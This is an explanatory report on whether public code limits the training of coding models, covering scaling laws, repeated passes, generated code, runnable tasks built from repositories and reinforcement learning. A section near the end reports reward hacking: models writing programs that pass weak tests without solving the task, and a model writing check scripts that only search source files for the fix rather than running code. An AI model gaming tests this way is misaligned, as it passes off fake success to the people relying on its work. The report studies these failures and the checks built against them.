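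The same shift has hurt public question sites. Stack Overflow, where programmers post problems and vote on each other's answers, receives far fewer new questions than it did before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Its older answers remain useful for training, but there is less public discussion of newer libraries and errors. Programmers now put many of these questions to AI assistants, and the companies that run them can keep the conversations. According to GitHub's *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science*, GitHub has used the inputs, outputs and code snippets of Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ users for training since 24 April, unless they opt out. Companies with popular assistants can therefore replace some of the lost public discussion with private data that is unavailable to developers who depend on public data.

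## Calculating what more code and more computing do to a model

By the end of 2031, the useful stock of public code will probably have slightly more than doubled, while a dollar will buy 4 to 7.5 times as much computing. A scaling law makes these two trends comparable by converting each into a reduction in a model's error. The most widely used one is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the error on text the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five values by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

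E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Some error always remains for code because programmers make arbitrary choices, such as whether to call a variable "total" or "sum", that no model can always guess. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from having too little data. The exponents a and b set how quickly those two terms shrink as parameters and data increase.

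The formula is known as the Chinchilla law, after a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Chinchilla beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with similar training compute because its developers used four times as much data. For ordinary text, this work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

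### A scaling law for code

In October 2025, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, published what they describe as the first large study of this kind for code. They trained 117 models on 2 to 128 billion tokens each. They give the range of model sizes as 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, although the largest model in their list of runs has 3.18 billion. The training code came from public GitHub projects up to November 2023, after removal of duplicates and low-quality files. They measured error on 6.3 million tokens of private production code, which the models were unlikely to have seen. The fitted formula is

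L = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983

Doubling the number of parameters cuts the size term by 29%, while doubling the amount of code cuts the data term by only 19%. Halving the size term takes about four times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about ten times as much code. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow gains from data to the way programs reuse the same syntax and patterns, which means a model has to be trained on a great deal of code to learn something new.

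They then tested the formula on three further models, training each with 5.36 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than any of the 117 runs used. The table also shows predictions from Farseer, an alternative formula they fitted to the same 117 runs.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Measured error | Chinchilla prediction | Farseer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 | 0.2657 | 0.2593 |
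| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 | 0.2623 | 0.2535 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 | 0.2629 | 0.2558 |

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives only 4.6 to 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for these models, probably because the listed sizes leave out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers.

The model with 150 tokens per parameter did best, so the rule of 20 does not apply to code. However, the model with 20 tokens per parameter had only 1.2% more error, despite being trained on little more than a third as much code. At this scale, a developer who is short of code can make up for most of the shortage with a larger model.

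Both formulas also predicted a lower error at 424 tokens per parameter than at 20, but the measured error was higher. A parabola through the three measured errors, plotted against the logarithm of the ratio, has its lowest point near 80 tokens per parameter. Three points are too few to determine the best ratio precisely, but they suggest that the formulas overstate how much data a code model needs.

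### Deriving the best split

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute C has to choose between a larger model and more data, because C = 6ND. The error is lowest when a 1% increase in N would reduce the size term by exactly as much as the matching 1% decrease in D would increase the data term:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Combining this with C = 6ND gives

N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b))

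where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)). With Luo and colleagues' values, G is 22.4 and the exponents are 0.381 for size and 0.619 for data. The optimal amount of code therefore grows as C^0.62. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the optimal amount of code grows by a factor of 5^0.62, or about 2.7, and the optimal model size by about 1.8.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Optimal parameters | Optimal tokens of code | Tokens per parameter |
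|---|---|---|---|
| 5.36 × 10²¹ | 2.1 billion | 420 billion | 200 |
| 2.8 × 10²³ | 9.6 billion | 4.9 trillion | 510 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 165 billion | 505 trillion | 3,060 |

The middle row shows the amount of compute for which one pass over the 4.9 trillion tokens of The Stack v3 is optimal. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Grok 4. With that much compute, the optimal dataset is about a hundred times the size of The Stack v3.

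That last figure is a very long extrapolation, to more than 90,000 times the compute of the largest runs that Luo and colleagues trained. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far researchers can extrapolate from small models to a larger model's results on mathematics problems. The predictions based on compute became reliable only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target. Those predictions were of success rates, not error, so the same limit may not apply here. Still, the last row is far outside that range, while the middle row is only about 50 times beyond the check.

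Leading models also learn from much more than code. Grok 4's training compute covered ordinary text and a large amount of reinforcement learning, so xAI did not need 500 trillion tokens of code. The formula describes a model that trains on code alone, in a single pass.

### Whether the error has a floor

Farseer comes from *Predictable Scale* (2025), which reports that it extrapolates better than the Chinchilla law on general text. It has the form

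L = f(N) + g(N)/D^h(N)

so the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model. In Luo and colleagues' fit, the exponent h falls from about 0.35 for their smallest models to 0.19 for their largest. The optimal number of tokens per parameter then rises even faster with compute than in the table above.

Farseer fitted the 117 runs slightly better than Chinchilla, with an average fitting error of 0.82% against 1.03%, and its predictions were closer in all three checks. The Chinchilla fit overestimated the model's error by 2% to 3% each time. Most of the error it predicted is the fixed floor of 0.2193, and its prediction for the part above the floor was 11% to 25% too high, which suggests that the floor itself may be too high.

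The two fits give very different forecasts for large models. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the Chinchilla fit predicts an error of 0.224 for the optimal model in the table, only 0.005 above its floor. The Farseer fit predicts roughly 0.14 for the same model and data. Its floor is practically zero (8 × 10⁻⁷), so under this fit the error can still fall a lot.

Luo and colleagues defend a limit near zero by pointing out that almost every sequence of 4,095 tokens occurs only once in a dataset, so only one token ever follows it there. This shows that a model could memorise its training data perfectly. In new code, however, several continuations can be equally reasonable, so the real limit is almost certainly above zero, though it may still be well below 0.2193.

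Training the 9.6-billion-parameter model in the table on 4.9 trillion tokens could help decide between the fits. Farseer predicts an error of about 0.21 for that model, which is below the Chinchilla floor. The run would need less than a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

### Differences between programming languages

Two months later, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined programming languages individually in a separate paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Code*. They made over 1,000 training runs, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and datasets of up to a trillion tokens. In 420 of these runs, they trained a model on 2 to 64 billion tokens of a single language.

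Python benefited most from larger models and more data, while Rust benefited much less. The fitted floor was lowest for C#, followed by Java and Rust, then Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, and highest for Python. Yang and colleagues attribute this order to how much freedom each language allows. C# has strict types and consistent naming conventions, whereas Python programmers can write the same thing in many ways. The value of new public code therefore depends partly on its language.

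They also tested whether one language helps a model learn another. Some models read 64 billion tokens of one language twice, and others read them once along with 64 billion tokens of a second language. For six of the seven languages, adding any other language worked better than a second pass. Adding C# to Java produced the largest gain, about 20%, though the paper's text and table give different starting errors for Java. For Python, every added language except Java increased the error by 1% to 3%.

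These results can guide the choice of training data. Yang and colleagues trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens each. One model's data was split equally among all seven languages, and the other's was weighted by language according to the fitted laws. The second model did better on average at writing programs and translating them between languages.

### Whether size or data matters more

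Yang and colleagues conclude that adding data improves code models more than adding parameters does. In the scaling law they fitted for their best mix of languages, the exponent is 0.2186 for parameters and 0.6859 for data. Doubling the data therefore cuts the data term by 38%, while doubling the parameters cuts the parameter term by 14%. Luo and colleagues found nearly the reverse.

Yang and colleagues' result implies that developers need relatively little new code as compute grows. If each doubling of data removes a large part of the data term, that term soon becomes small, and most of the remaining error comes from the model's limited size. The optimal amount of data then grows only as C^0.24, where C is compute.

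Ordinary text falls between the two. Muennighoff and colleagues note that the original Chinchilla analysis found nearly equal exponents, so data grows roughly as C^0.5. For web text, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) reports fitted exponents of 0.30 for size and 0.43 for data. The last column below applies each exponent to the same starting point, Luo and colleagues' best check run with 341 billion tokens.

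| Source of the exponents | Optimal data grows as | Yearly growth if compute grows 5× | Optimal tokens at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, code | C^0.62 | 2.7× | 410 trillion |
| Original Chinchilla analysis, text | C^0.50 | 2.2× | 104 trillion |
| Lovelace and colleagues, web text | C^0.41 | 1.9× | 38 trillion |
| Yang and colleagues, code | C^0.24 | 1.5× | 5.4 trillion |

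The answers in the last column differ by a factor of about 75, so nobody can yet say how much code the largest training runs could use.

The two code studies measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict. Luo and colleagues measured error on ordinary production code. Yang and colleagues' combined law covers both writing code and translating it, and much of their training data consisted of the same programs in several languages. Yang and colleagues' fits also look unstable, because the size exponent ranges from 0.07 to 1.32 across pairs of languages and the data exponent from 0.08 to 1.20. Those ranges are far wider than real differences between languages are likely to explain.

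Luo and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they tested their formula on runs that used more compute than the runs they used to fit it. But in that test, the formula appeared to overstate the need for data, so an exponent between 0.4 and 0.6 seems most plausible.

### Comparing the demand for code with the supply

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the optimal amount of code grows by at least 48% a year under every exponent in the table, while public code grows by about 25%. With Luo and colleagues' exponent, the optimal amount would grow 146-fold in five years, while public code would grow about threefold.

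For a developer with a constant budget, however, the supply of code would roughly keep up with falling computing prices. Cheaper chips alone would multiply training compute by 4 to 7.5 over five years, which would raise the optimal amount of code by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5. Public code is likely to grow about 3.1-fold, or 2.3-fold if only useful code counts. Supply falls behind because developers are also spending much more on each training run.

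The formula also shows how much each trend reduces error. Suppose a developer starts with the 9.6-billion-parameter model trained on one pass over 4.9 trillion tokens. Its predicted error is 0.0201 above the floor. The table shows what happens after five years if the developer still makes only one pass over the code.

| Growth in compute | Growth in code | Error above the floor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
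| 7.3× (cheaper chips only) | None | 0.0154 | −24% |
| 7.3× (cheaper chips only) | 3.1× | 0.0140 | −31% |
| 3,125× (fivefold a year) | None | 0.0126 | −37% |
| 3,125× (fivefold a year) | 3.1× | 0.0092 | −54% |
| 3,125× (fivefold a year) | 146× (optimal) | 0.0046 | −77% |

With a constant budget, cheaper chips account for most of the improvement, and the growth of public code adds only seven percentage points. When spending also rises, new code adds seventeen points, because the model is by then so large that a lack of data causes almost all its remaining error. More code without more compute wouldn't help this developer, since the starting model already divides its compute optimally between model size and training data.

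These percentages depend on the Chinchilla fit and its floor, and they describe error, which does not translate directly into success on programming tasks. They also assume that a developer cannot compensate for a shortage of code, but there are several ways to get more from the same data.

### Repeated passes

The simplest is to train on the same code more than once. In work first released in 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models on web text, with up to 9 billion parameters. For a fixed amount of compute, up to four passes over the same data were almost as good as one pass over new data. The benefit then shrank quickly, and by about 40 passes further repetition was worthless. They describe this with a formula for effective data:

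effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. However many passes a developer makes, the data is never worth more than U × (1 + R*) new tokens. Lovelace and colleagues put R* at 7.8 for their own runs and 23.8 for those of Muennighoff and colleagues. Four passes are then worth between 3.5 and 3.8 passes over new data. For public code growing at 25% a year, that equals nearly six years of growth.

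Lovelace and colleagues argue that this formula leaves out an important effect. After enough repetition, error on new text starts to rise, because the model memorises its training data instead of learning general patterns. They treat repeated tokens as if they were new and add a penalty of

P × R × N/U

so repetition does more damage when the model is large compared with its dataset. On their own runs with repeated data, this version explained 95% of the variation in error, against 58% for the effective-data formula.

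Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models and more passes over the data, whereas Lovelace and colleagues recommend the opposite. They traced the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from another team's experiments. With constants refitted to Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs, their original method also favoured larger models. In a direct test by Lovelace and colleagues, with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a 2.2-billion-parameter model that made three passes clearly beat a 950-million-parameter model that made seven.

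They also found that developers can make repetition less harmful by using strong weight decay, a setting that keeps pushing a model's parameters towards zero. This reduced the penalty by about 70%, but it made results worse when the model saw its data only once.

By this formula, memorisation should hardly affect a code model with 9.6 billion parameters and 4.9 trillion unique tokens, because it has only 0.002 parameters per token. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reports much less optimistic results. In its experiments, repeated tokens lost value as models grew and as data per parameter rose. When the results were extrapolated to larger models, the four-pass rule held only near 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter. For the 9.6-billion-parameter code model, the paper's formula implies that extra passes, however many,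 could be worth at most about a third of the original data.

Neither group fitted its formula to models with more than about a billion parameters, and both used general text. Until someone runs the experiment on code with larger models, a forecaster should assume that repetition can increase the effective supply by a factor between 1.3 and 3.8.

One experiment did use code. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary model and a diffusion model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion unique Python tokens, with a budget of about 1.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 150 passes. The diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens in any order, overtook the ordinary one. Each pass hides different tokens, so the diffusion model gets a new exercise from the same file.

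*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of this advantage to hiding part of the input. Models trained this way kept improving on repeated data while an ordinary model got worse, and also using the diffusion training objective made almost no difference. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise to the input helped ordinary models but did not close the gap. Either way, how much a developer gains from repeating data depends on the training method as well as the data.

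### Mixing code with ordinary text

Developers can usefully repeat scarce data more times when they mix it with plentiful data. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) did more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a small dataset, such as German text or mathematical web pages, into a much larger one. The best number of passes over the small dataset was as high as 15 to 20. They did not test code, and their largest model had 805 million parameters.

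The number of passes in a mixture is

passes = share of the mixture × total training tokens ÷ unique tokens

If a developer trains a model on 60 trillion tokens and a third of them are code, training makes about four passes over a 4.9-trillion-token code dataset. A developer can therefore make code a large share of a general model's training data without repeating the code very often.

It is less clear whether ordinary text improves a model's coding. Luo and colleagues repeated their 117 runs with a mixture of 70% code and 30% text, and again with the proportions reversed. When code was scarce, the 70% code mixture gave small models a lower error than code alone. For a model with 31.6 million parameters, this advantage lasted until training included almost 300 code tokens per parameter. At 940 million parameters, code alone was better at every ratio of code tokens to parameters. The result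 for the smallest models is extrapolated from the fitted formula, since no model they trained had fewer than about 200 million parameters.

These comparisons count only code tokens, so the models trained on mixtures read extra text and used more compute, yet the larger ones still did worse. That is a reason not to count ordinary text as a replacement for missing code. But the test measured only how well a model predicts production code. A programmer's assistant also has to understand requests, documentation and bug reports in ordinary language. Pure code is unlikely to teach that well, so developers still have good reason to include ordinary text.

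Training on code seems to help a model learn ordinary language. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python to scarce English text could double the effective amount of data, even on tests that involved only natural language. For learning a programming language, Yang and colleagues' results suggest that adding code in other languages works better than a second pass over the same code, except when the language being learned is Python.

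### Selecting better code

A developer can also try to make each token more useful. In the scaling law, a token twice as useful as the average counts as two tokens. Doubling the average usefulness of the code would therefore have the same effect as about three years of growth in public code. Luo and colleagues recommend giving complex code more weight, because most models learn the common patterns early in training.

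But strict selection leaves less data, so the developer has to repeat it more often. Suppose a filter keeps a quarter of the code and the developer makes four passes over it. By the more optimistic estimates above, those four passes are worth 3.5 to 3.8 passes over new data, so the selected code counts for 87% to 95% of the original amount. The filter helps only if the tokens it keeps are at least 5% to 15% more useful than average. If repetition is worth as little as Qin and colleagues' formula implies, those tokens would have to be about three times as useful as average.

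Sedova and colleagues tested this trade-off on web text by comparing the top 1% of documents, ranked by quality, with broader selections. In short training runs, a selection covering most of the top 5% did best. Beyond about 5 billion training tokens, one covering most of the top 10% overtook it. After 30 billion tokens, the model trained on that broader selection had an error of 2.33, while the model trained on the top 1% had an error of 2.80 because it had seen the same documents too often.

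The best filter therefore becomes less strict as training compute grows. Removing the quality filters from The Stack v3 would bring it to about 31 trillion tokens, assuming the same number of bytes per token. That is more than the filtered dataset is likely to reach by the end of 2031, though the extra tokens are probably worth much less on average. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly when the original data was noisy, and raw public code is very noisy.

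## Using computing where public code runs short

Developers get more out of existing code by training on it repeatedly and filtering it more strictly. They can also use computing to generate new training material or to let a model work longer when someone uses it. How far these methods make up for the shortage of public code depends on what each one needs besides computing.

### Generated code

A developer can have one model write training text for another. A model asked only for programming exercises tends to repeat itself, so most developers give it real files to rewrite or use as the basis for new problems.

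Recent open models use a lot of generated code. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports more than 8 trillion generated tokens, about 800 billion of them code. If The Stack v3's 4.9 trillion tokens grow by 25% a year, 800 billion tokens equals about eight months of growth in public code. The five parts of Nvidia's second code dataset listed in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) total about 413 billion generated tokens, and the model described there was trained on each part twice. By comparison, Nvidia's third code dataset contains 173 billion tokens of new code from GitHub, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

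Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UltraData-Code*, compared generated and natural code using equal amounts of training. They cleaned a collection of public repositories, removed near-duplicates and used small classifiers to pick out files containing algorithms. They used the model DeepSeek-v4-flash to turn some of those files into about 150 billion tokens of exercises, each with a task, an explanation, a solution and tests. They then trained copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on different mixtures, using only the tasks and solutions from the exercises. The scores below are averages over four sets of short Python problems.

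| Training data | Score after 10 billion tokens | Score after 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public code | 23.6% | 27.0% |
| Selected public code | 31.4% | 47.0% |
| Half selected code, half generated exercises | 39.8% | 57.1% |

Improving the quality of the data helped more than adding to it. A model trained on 10 billion tokens of the half-generated mixture scored almost 13 points higher than one trained on 100 billion tokens of cleaned public code.

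The experiment probably overstates the benefit of generated code, because the exercises have the same form as the test problems, a short task followed by a solution. DeepSeek-v4-flash is also far more capable than the model trained on its output, so part of the gain is distillation. A developer training the world's best model has no stronger model to distill. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also found that generated code complements raw code, particularly in smaller models.

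In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) compared training on generated code with repeated passes over raw code. They produced more than 500 billion tokens of rewritten programs, questions, developer tasks and conversations, plus 350 billion tokens of reasoning. For the question-and-answer part, they ran every program and discarded the samples that failed, about 28% of the total.

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, while training on it takes about 6. If one model generates text and another of the same size trains on it once, generation adds about a third to the compute used for training. If 28% of the generated text is discarded, generation adds almost half, not counting the compute the first model uses to process source files.

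Gupta and colleagues gave copies of a 3-billion-parameter model 600 billion tokens of further training. A copy that made five passes over raw code scored 31.1% on HumanEval and 52.9% on MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. Another that made one pass over varied generated data scored 46.3% and 43.9%. After both had trained on the same five million Python exercises, the copy that had learned from generated data led by about six points on each test.

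After training on 100 billion tokens of rewritten programs alone, the model scored 5.6% on MBPP, compared with 58.7% for raw code. The rewriting model had changed unusual function names to fit Python's style guide. The trained model did the same during the test, so it failed checks that called functions by their original names. Mixing in an equal amount of raw code raised the score to 60.3%. The drop is weak evidence of poor programming skill, but it shows that rewriting can remove variety a model needs.

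### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts, so it doesn't need a stronger model to imitate. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in detail, using MiMo-V2.5, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

To create each task, an agent deletes one piece of functionality from a real project. MiMo-V2.5 receives the remaining code and a description of what is missing. It can read files, edit them and run commands for up to 500 turns, but it can't see the tests. When it finishes, the training software adds the tests and runs them. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

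The model makes 32 separate attempts at each task, and the software compares each one with the average:

advantage = reward − average reward of the 32 attempts

If 8 of the 32 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed one has −0.25. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The updated model then starts on another batch of tasks.

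When every attempt at a task passes or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task. A model with a 1% chance of solving a task will fail all 32 attempts 72% of the time. A task is useful only while it is neither too hard nor too easy, so a model needs harder tasks as it improves.

Ye and colleagues trained a model on 5,545 tasks. Its success rate on DeepSWE, a benchmark of repairs to existing software, rose from 10.0% to 21.7%. On ProgramBench, which involves writing whole programs, it passed at least 95% of the tests on 21.5% of tasks, up from 4.5%. Neither benchmark shared tasks with the training set.

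### Turning repositories into runnable tasks

Public code supplies these tasks as well as text for pretraining. A usable task needs a project that installs and runs, a description of a problem, and tests that fail before the problem is solved and pass afterwards.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, got 128 Python projects running and then broke them on purpose. A language model rewrote functions badly or undid old changes, and a simple program altered operators or deleted conditions. About half of these edits made at least one working test fail, which left 50,137 tasks. The collection cost $1,360 and took one researcher about 20 hours. That price included written descriptions for only about 10,000 tasks, and describing all of them would have raised it to roughly $2,400, or five cents per task.

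Other teams recover tasks from a project's history. A pull request that fixes a reported bug and adds a test already contains a problem, a solution and a check. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) started with 29.5 million pull requests. Only 8.6 million changed or added tests, and 806,000 of those were linked to a bug report or similar request. After dropping less active repositories, they tried to build 584,000 tasks and got 41,349 to work. Filters for vague descriptions and unstable tests left 32,079. Using a language model to install the projects cost about $1,900, and building and checking the tasks took 26,400 hours of machine time.

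In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained 25 times as many tasks from a similar number of pull requests. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe another collection, Scale-SWE.

| Collection | Starting material | Finished tasks | Share of pull requests that became tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 128 repositories | 50,137 | Does not apply |
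| SWE-rebench V2 | 29.5 million pull requests | 32,079 | 0.1% |
| Scale-SWE | 6 million pull requests | 100,000 | 1.7% |
| SWE-Universe | 33.3 million pull requests | 807,693 | 2.4% |
| CodeMidas | 3,185 projects | 5,545 | Does not apply |

Most of the difference between SWE-rebench V2 and SWE-Universe comes from how hard each team tried to get projects running. Badertdinov and colleagues tried once to install each repository and reused the result for all of that repository's tasks, so only about 7% of their candidates worked. The agent in SWE-Universe built each task separately, checked its work on the broken and repaired versions, and tried again if the check failed. About three-quarters of its candidates worked. Developers can therefore get many more tasks from the same public code by using more computing.

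CodeMidas needs only source code, so it also works for projects without bug reports or tests. An agent finds a feature, writes a description of its behaviour, deletes the code and writes tests by running the original. This makes far more public code usable, although Ye and colleagues kept fewer than two tasks per project after strict checks.

Training on these collections has produced large gains. Yang, Lieret and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,016 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 33.4 points to 40.2%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter model on 500,000 successful attempts by a larger model. Its score rose from 50.3% to over 61% on the same test, and from about 31% to over 46% on a version with other programming languages. Those 500,000 attempts came to 30 billion tokens, less than 1% of The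 Stack v3. Both models learned by imitating a more capable one. In a separate experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise a 30-billion-parameter model's score on the multilingual version from about 32% to 42%.

### Many attempts and long runs

Computing can also improve results after training ends. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes an early demonstration, a DeepMind system built for programming contests. AlphaCode wrote a large number of programs for each problem, removed those that failed the example tests, grouped the rest and submitted at most ten. It solved 34.2% of the problems set aside for testing, and its average position in ten simulated contests was slightly below the middle of the field.

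If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Repeated attempts help less than this in practice because some tasks are much harder than others. Badertdinov and colleagues measured this for an agent installing 103 software projects.

| Attempts per project | Measured success | Success if all projects were equally hard |
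|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 44.4% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 52.2% | 79.4% |
| 10 | 62.7% | 95.8% |

An agent that makes all ten attempts every time uses ten times as much computing as one that makes a single attempt, and has 2.3 times as many successes. Each success therefore takes more than four times as much computing.

The measured figures also depend on someone being able to recognise a successful attempt. That is easy for an installation, but a programmer who asks for a new feature often has no complete set of tests. *R2E-Gym* (2025) combined an agent that writes tests with a model that judges attempts without running them. Each caught mistakes that the other missed, and with both, the system scored 51% on SWE-bench Verified.

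Another option is to let one attempt run longer. In *SWE-Dev* (2025), agents solved more tasks when they could take more turns, and larger models improved more, but the gains shrank as the turn limit rose. Longer reasoning can also lower a score. When Gupta and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b predict line by line what programs would do, its score fell from 17.0% at medium reasoning effort to 8.9% at high effort, because it often reached its length limit before answering.

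A model may not need longer runs as it improves. During the training that Ye and colleagues describe, MiMo-V2.5 went from 37 to 50 turns per task when fixing reported problems, but from 155 to 123 when writing whole programs. In both cases, it looked through more files before its first edit.

The cost of a solved task is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. In January 2026, *SWE-Replay* reported an average cost of $1.52 per task with 60.0% of tasks solved, or about $2.53 per solved task. Its method cut the cost of repeated attempts by up to 17.4% by restarting from promising points in earlier ones.

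Costs vary widely with the model. In SWE-rebench V2, an installation attempt used about 214,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and cost nine cents. About one repository in five was installed successfully, so each success cost roughly 44 cents. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, the same tokens would cost $1.75. Fable 5.2 would need fewer attempts, but even if it never failed, each success would cost four times as much. Running a cheap model repeatedly can therefore be the better choice for routine work whose results can be checked reliably.

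### Private code and records of use

Most contributions on GitHub go to private repositories, which crawlers cannot reach. The CodeMidas method needs only source code, so a company could use it to turn its own private repositories into training tasks without publishing any of the code.

Records of people working with coding agents may be even more valuable. They can show what a programmer asked for, what the agent tried, and which changes the programmer kept. These records resemble the successful attempts in SWE-Universe, except that the requests come from real work and a person has judged the result. That judgement is less reliable than a test, because people accept code with bugs and reject good code for reasons they don't record.

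GitHub openly uses data from individual Copilot users, but developers disclose much less about the tasks they build. In early 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues noted that large developers had built between 10,000 and 100,000 software tasks without disclosing the technical details. *GLM-5* (2026) is more open than most, describing more than 10,000 runnable tasks built from real bug reports and fixes in thousands of repositories. Outsiders still can't work out how much of the progress in leading models comes from private data, so any estimate of what public code contributes could be too high.

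### Where the gains flatten

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of general AI capabilities. Growth in the best score on this index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and leading laboratories began to focus more on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have caused the acceleration, but larger budgets, better data or other changes could also explain it.

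Published training curves rise quickly at first and then more slowly. In the CodeMidas run, success on 200 held-out tasks rose from 35.0% to 44.7%. Most of the improvement came in the first 40 steps, and the score then stayed 8 to 10 points above its starting level until step 70.

The experiment was too small for that plateau to show where a large laboratory's gains would stop. If each step used 32 tasks with 32 attempts each, 70 steps involved about 72,000 attempts. At 60,000 tokens per attempt, the average in SWE-Universe's training data, that is 4.3 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of The Stack v3.

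Training on more examples helps, but each additional example adds less. In *SWE-Dev*, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 13.0% of tasks after learning from 574 recorded attempts and 22.8% after learning from 16,639. Each doubling of the number of attempts added about two percentage points. If that trend held, another ten points would take about half a million attempts.

Ye and colleagues also trained on random subsets of their tasks, and on about 8,000 tasks they had not cleaned or checked.

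| Training tasks | DeepSWE | Held-out CodeMidas tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 checked | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 checked | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 checked | 21.7% | 44.7% |
| 8,000 unchecked | 17.1% | 40.2% |

Training on 1,000 checked tasks worked at least as well as training on 8,000 unchecked ones. The evidence that 5,545 tasks are better than 3,000 is weaker. If each step used 32 tasks, both models trained on about 2,240 different tasks from the same source over 70 steps, so the difference between them could be chance.

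### Tests that reward the wrong programs

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write whatever earns the reward, including programs that pass the tests without solving the task. Li and colleagues found that in earlier collections of contest problems, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed every test were wrong. Adding more tests cut that share to 4% in their own collection.

Weak tests do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose 3% of attempts pass the tests through a loophole. If the model properly solves a task half the time, about 6% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If it solves the task only 2% of the time, 60% are wrong, and training mostly teaches the loophole. Tests that were good enough for a weak model's easy tasks may therefore be useless for the harder tasks that a better model needs.

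Models also find shortcuts when they write the tests. SWE-Universe required a script that failed on the broken version of a project and passed on the repaired one. Some models wrote scripts that only searched the source files for the repair's text and never ran the program. On 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script that could tell the versions apart in 85.0% of cases, but the script also passed a check for this trick in only 77.8%, so about one in twelve of its apparent successes was fake. During construction, SWE-Universe had the same model that wrote the scripts inspect each one and reject the fakes, which made the agent try again.

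Tests can also reject correct work. Badertdinov and colleagues found tests that required function names missing from the task description, and tests that failed because of unrelated code. They used a language model to label tasks that had such problems. Within three attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28% of a sample of clean tasks but only 8% of the labelled ones. Training on faulty tasks wastes computing and can make a model less likely to write good solutions.

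Ye and colleagues dealt with both kinds of error by using more computing before training began. One agent searched each project for leftovers of the deleted code, such as compiled files and cached copies, that would let a model cheat. Another reviewed sample solutions and looked for mismatches between the description and the tests. They also dropped any task that a leading model always solved or never solved.

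### Whether computing removes the limit

The argument that computing can make up for a shortage of public code starts with the number of possible tasks. SWE-Universe has about 146 times as many tasks as the CodeMidas run used, and SWE-smith made an average of almost 400 from each repository for a few cents per task. The model can attempt each task many times, and every attempt produces new text to learn from. Better agents can also install more projects and write better tests, so the supply of tasks should grow even if people publish no more code.

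One objection is that these tasks are too small for the best models. The median task in SWE-rebench V2 changes 34 lines in three files, and the median solution in CodeMidas has 142 lines, but leading agents now work for days across several repositories. *Combinatorial Synthesis* (2026) argues that generated problems mostly stay close to existing ones, so they may lack the variety and difficulty that long reinforcement learning needs.

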